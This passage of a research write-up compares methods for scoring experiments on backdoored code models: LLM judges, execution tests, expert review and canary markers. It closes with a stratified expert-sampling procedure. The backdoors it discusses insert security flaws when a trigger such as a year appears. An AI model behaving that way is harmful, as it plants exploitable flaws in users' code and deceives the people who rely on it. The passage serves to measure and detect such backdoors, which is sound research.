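| Method | What it counts as a vulnerability | Likely verdict on this function | Main cost |
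|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | Code that fits the description in its instructions | Secure if asked whether the code tries to stop path traversal, uncertain if asked whether it succeeds | Usually cents or less per answer |
| Execution test | An attack that works when the code runs | Secure against the usual attack, insecure if the test tries a neighbouring folder | Writing tests for each task |
| Expert review | Code the reviewer believes an attacker could exploit | Insecure | Ten minutes or more per answer |
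| Canary | A fixed marker line | No marker, so no sign of the trigger | Almost nothing |

### LLM judges

In the San José State replication, GPT-4o mini judged answers using a strict rubric for one target weakness per prompt, and could mark an answer as unclear. An optional lenient pass then changed some unclear answers to insecure if any snippet contained the target weakness. This pass could wrongly label as insecure an answer that shows an unsafe database query as a warning and then gives the safe version. The backdoor effect was only about six answers out of 120, so changing how a few unclear answers are labeled could change it substantially.

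Easley and Farquhar had their judge compare each answer with a secure and an insecure one, and asked it only whether the model had attempted to prevent the flaw. Without this wording, they found, the judge flagged trivial faults and called all code insecure. A judge that flags everything has perfect recall but would give a trigger gap of zero for any backdoor. Easley and Farquhar compared the judge's verdicts with human judgement only informally, and described the results as reasonable without giving an agreement rate.

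Reference answers make the judge's task easier, but they also tie the score to the flaw that the dataset was built to test. Suppose a request asks for a page listing a customer's orders, and the two references differ only in how they build the SQL query. If a backdoored model writes a safe query but puts the customer's name into the page without escaping it, the judge should call the answer secure despite the cross-site scripting flaw. A model that had learned a general rule could therefore insert a different flaw without it being counted. Bowen and colleagues' search for a single insecure setting has the same problem, as does a rubric for one target weakness.

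Easley and Farquhar's judge also gives credit for attempted protections, even flawed ones. It would probably count the `startswith` check above as secure, because the check is a real attempt to stop path traversal. This approach was reasonable because small models make many accidental mistakes, and Easley and Farquhar wanted to know whether the model had tried to write secure code. But their score measures missing protections better than it measures exploitable code.

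There is little evidence about how accurate such judges are. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models' verdicts on 1,405 Java functions and 1,281 Python functions with test results. The models judged whether the code worked, not whether it was secure, and had no reference answer. The best judge, GPT-4-turbo, barely agreed with the tests, with a Cohen's κ of 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python, where 0 is chance agreement.

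In Java, GPT-4-turbo accepted 72% of the correct functions but also 50% of the wrong ones. As a detector of wrong code, it had a recall of 0.50 and a false-positive rate of 0.28. The difference, 0.22, is almost the same as CodeQL's 0.23 for security flaws in the study by Firouzi and Ghafari. Newer, more capable models are probably better judges, and Crupi and colleagues expected a reference answer to help substantially. Still, a judge needs to be tested on the flaws it will score, just as an analyser does.

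*Security of LLM-generated Code* checked the same 567 Python programs with CodeQL and GPT-4o, but used them for different weakness classes. CodeQL reported 559 vulnerabilities in six classes, and GPT-4o reported 436 in six others, where CodeQL's queries had found nothing. The totals therefore can't show how often the two tools agree or which has the higher recall. GPT-4o reported 51 cases of SQL injection, for example, and CodeQL reported none. CodeQL may have missed real flaws or GPT-4o may have raised false alarms, and only an independent count of the real cases would show which.

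### Using a model to filter an analyser's alerts

A language model can also review only the programs that an analyser has flagged. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 433 alarms from an analyser at Tencent. Developers had already found that 328 were false and 105 were real bugs, such as divisions by zero. With a basic prompt, four models removed 26–52% of the false alarms and kept 62–84% of the real bugs. The best method combined a model with static analysis of whether the program could reach the suspected bug. It removed 94–98% of the false alarms and kept 75–88% of the real bugs.

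Some filters remove false alarms mainly by dismissing most alerts, including real ones. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) gave models a sample of 50 CodeQL alerts from real Java projects, along with tools for exploring the code. GPT-5 in the OpenHands agent framework removed 93.3% of the false alarms but also dismissed two thirds of the real vulnerabilities. Claude Sonnet 4 in the same framework removed 67.7% of the false alarms and dismissed about one in ten real vulnerabilities. Claude Sonnet 4 did much better on 50 C and C++ alerts with another framework, SWE-agent, removing 21 of the 22 false alarms and dismissing only one of the 28 real problems.

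Even a perfect filter cannot recover a flaw that the analyser never flagged, because the filter never sees that program. Its effect on the error rates is a simple multiplication:

> combined recall = analyser's recall × share of real alerts kept
>
> combined false-positive rate = analyser's false-positive rate × share of false alerts kept

For example, CodeQL had a recall of 0.34 and a false-positive rate of 0.11 in Firouzi and Ghafari's study, and a Tencent filter kept 88% of real bugs and removed 94% of false alarms. Together, they would have a recall of about 0.30 and a false-positive rate of about 0.007. If a trigger raised the true insecure rate from 10% to 50%, the filtered results would show a rise from 3.6% to 15.3%. This fourfold increase is much closer to the true fivefold increase than the 1.7-fold increase CodeQL would show alone, but the filtered results would still miss 70%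 of the vulnerable programs.

For a weakness class that the analyser has no rule for, the combined recall of analyser and filter is zero. Filters also work unevenly across classes. In Xiong and Zhang's tests on the OWASP Benchmark, a collection of small Java programs with known answers, GPT-5 without an agent framework removed nearly all the false alarms for SQL injection but only 1.7% of those for weak cryptography. Such differences would distort a comparison between classes, as an analyser's uneven recall does.

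### Tests that attack the running code

An execution test checks what the code does, regardless of how the model wrote it. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 119 tasks scored this way, covering 31 weakness classes in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. Each task has one set of tests for whether the code works and another for whether it resists an attack.

In one task, the program redirects a visitor to a web address the visitor supplies. The functional tests for such a task might check that the code accepts addresses on a trusted domain and rejects unrelated ones. The security test could then supply an attacker's address that merely contains the trusted domain's name. Code that searches the address for that name would pass the functional tests and fail the security test. CodeQL has a rule for this mistake, but Peng and colleagues found that it missed insecure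 versions after small changes in wording and flagged a secure version.

The tests vary by flaw. For a flaw that lets an attacker stall a program, they check whether the program finishes within a time limit. For memory errors in C, they compile the code with a tool that reports invalid memory access while the program runs. Every task also comes with a secure solution that passes all the tests and an insecure one that passes only the functional tests. This shows that the task can be solved securely and that the attack works on a vulnerable answer.

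The functional tests are essential because a program that does nothing will survive most attacks. They also make it possible to measure the kind of code that a backdoor is supposed to produce, which works but is vulnerable:

> functionality-security gap = share of answers that work − share that work and pass the security tests

Dividing this gap by the share of answers that work gives the insecure rate among working answers. If, without the trigger, 80% of a model's answers work and 50% both work and pass the security tests, the gap is 30 points and 37.5% of working answers are insecure. If the trigger halves both shares, to 40% and 25%, the gap falls to 15 points but the insecure rate stays at 37.5%. In this example, the trigger makes the model worse at coding, but there is no sign that it makes working code less secure.

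Current models still leave a large gap. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* ran the CWEval tasks 100 times on each of its 32 models. In all seven model families, the newest release wrote working, secure code more often than the oldest one tested, but no family closed the gap. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had as wide a gap as earlier researchers had reported for Meta's Llama models.

*BaxBench* (2025) tests whole web backends, the server side of an application. It combines 28 scenarios with different programming frameworks to make 392 tasks. It runs each answer in an isolated container and applies functional tests and attacks through the answer's network interface. It then searches the container's files for passwords, unencrypted secrets and traces of successful attacks. According to *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, the attacks succeeded against around half of the backends that passed the functional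 tests.

None of the six code-backdoor experiments compared earlier used execution tests to score its payload, and both CWEval studies tested ordinary models. CWEval would suit a backdoored model because its prompts avoid hints about security, unlike those in Easley and Farquhar's JavaScript test. Its weakness classes also include both close relatives of SQL injection, such as XPath injection, and distant ones, such as failing to verify a digital signature.

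Its main weakness for this purpose is its small size. It has 119 tasks in 31 classes, so each class averages fewer than four tasks across all five languages combined. Asking for 100 answers to each task measures performance on those tasks precisely but gives little evidence about other tasks in the same class. Ordinary models also fail the log injection tasks so often that a backdoor could raise the failure rate very little.

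*AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) creates more tasks by having a language model write new scenarios, along with their functional tests and attacks. Its tests agreed closely with BaxBench's expert-written tests, and its security tests were more thorough. The new tasks more than doubled the benchmark's size.

Tests can also be wrong. Before their study of LLM judges, Crupi and colleagues checked the 460 problems in CoderEval, a benchmark of functional correctness, and discarded 86. In 59, the benchmark's own solution failed its tests. In the other 27, the tests passed an empty function or one that returned a fixed value.

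Even sound tests show only that particular attacks failed. The `report` function above would pass if the only attack tested was `../../etc/passwd`, and a program with a flaw in one feature will pass if the attack targets another. Some flaws are also hard to detect by running the program. A skipped certificate check is easy to test by connecting to a server with a bad certificate, but a predictable password-reset code can look as random as a secure one.

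### Expert review

Experts can notice flaws that nobody wrote a rule or an attack for, so researchers usually judge the other methods against expert review. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* cites an earlier study of GitHub Copilot code in which CodeQL found the intended weakness in 18.46% of samples and manual inspection found it in 73.84%. Even if all of CodeQL's alerts were correct, its recall was only 25%.

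But experts also disagree. Xiong and Zhang had two people label the 50 C and C++ alerts from real projects, and the two labelers agreed on 43 (κ = 0.725). Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers agreed more closely, but they had only one known weakness to look for in each program. Reviewers who look for any flaw in a backdoored model's code would probably agree less often, because they would have to decide which flaws are present and which matter.

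Time is the larger obstacle. Tencent's developers spent about 10 minutes per alarm in each round of review, and many alarms needed two rounds. In Xiong and Zhang's study, one reviewer took about 20 hours to label 48 of the Java alerts, or 25 minutes each. The four-group experiment described earlier would produce 4,800 answers per seed, which would take one reviewer 800 hours to read at 10 minutes each. Short answers may take less time than alarms in a large project, but reading them all would still be impractical for most groups. An LLM judge would cost about $5 to $580 per seed at the prices Du and colleagues report, which range from $0.0011 to $0.12 per alarm.

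### Canaries

Scoring a canary takes only a text search. Mada's search produced no false positives and could miss a marker only if the model wrote it differently.

With no false alarms, even a rare response to the trigger is easy to detect. If the trigger worked in only 5% of answers, 60 prompts would give a 95% chance of seeing the marker at least once. The backdoor effect in the San José State replication was about the same size, but detecting it would take roughly 1,400 prompts per condition because insecure code also appears without the trigger.

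However, a canary shows only whether the trigger worked, so a search for the marker would ignore the flaw in the `report` function entirely.

Canaries are therefore most useful alongside a real payload. Suppose a model with a year trigger inserts no vulnerabilities in Go. If a second copy, trained with the same trigger and a canary, writes its marker in Go, then the trigger probably works there but the vulnerability didn't transfer. If the marker is missing too, the first result is little evidence about whether the vulnerability transfers. The comparison isn't conclusive because two copies of a model can learn their triggers differently.

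Other parts of a canary experiment may still need a less exact scoring method. Mada counted the reported bug as repaired if a model's output contained the lines of a reference solution. Programmers can usually fix a bug in several ways, so this method should reject some correct repairs. That makes the models' perfect repair rate even harder to believe for real kernel code.

### A combined procedure

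A good scoring procedure would apply the faster methods to every answer and use experts only to measure how often those methods are wrong.

1. Before generating any code, the experimenters fix the analyser's version and rules, the judge's instructions and the treatment of unclear answers. They use the same settings for every model and both years.
2. They run execution tests on every task that has them. A successful attack settles that the answer is vulnerable. A failed attack leaves open whether it has another flaw.
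3. They run an analyser and an LLM judge on every answer. The judge sees the request without the year, and it looks for any serious flaw as well as the expected one. They record the two kinds of flaw separately.
4. Experts read a random sample from each condition, including answers that no method flagged. They don't know the year, the model or the automatic verdicts, and the experimenters remove any mention of the year from the code. Two experts read part of the sample independently to measure how often they agree.

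Sampling separately according to the automatic verdicts makes the reading more efficient. In this invented example, a backdoored model has written 1,000 answers with the trigger to tasks that have no execution tests:

| Automatic verdict | Answers | Read by experts | Vulnerable among those read | Estimated vulnerable answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Analyser and judge both flagged it | 300 | 50 | 45 | 270 |
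| Only one flagged it | 200 | 50 | 25 | 100 |
| Neither flagged it | 500 | 50 | 5 | 50 |

An estimated 42% of the 1,000 answers are insecure. Counting only the answers that both methods flagged would have given 30%, and counting those that either flagged would have given 50%. Because the experts read only a sample, the estimate for these 1,000 answers has a margin of error of about ±5 points. A purely random sample would need about 260 readings instead of 150 to be as precise.

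The experimenters would repeat this for the answers without the trigger, and the trigger gap would be the difference between the two estimated rates. To estimate the backdoor effect, they would also need a sample from the unmodified model. Because experts would read code from every condition, the estimates wouldn't depend on the analyser or the judge having the same error rates with and without the trigger.

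Trained and held-out weakness classes also need separate samples, because error rates can differ between them. The four-group experiment has 24 combinations of test group, year and model. Reading 50 answers from each would take one reviewer about 200 hours at 10 minutes per answer, a quarter of the time needed to read everything. If that is too much, the experts could start with the backdoored model's answers for the distant classes, where the automatic methods are most likely to miss real transfer.
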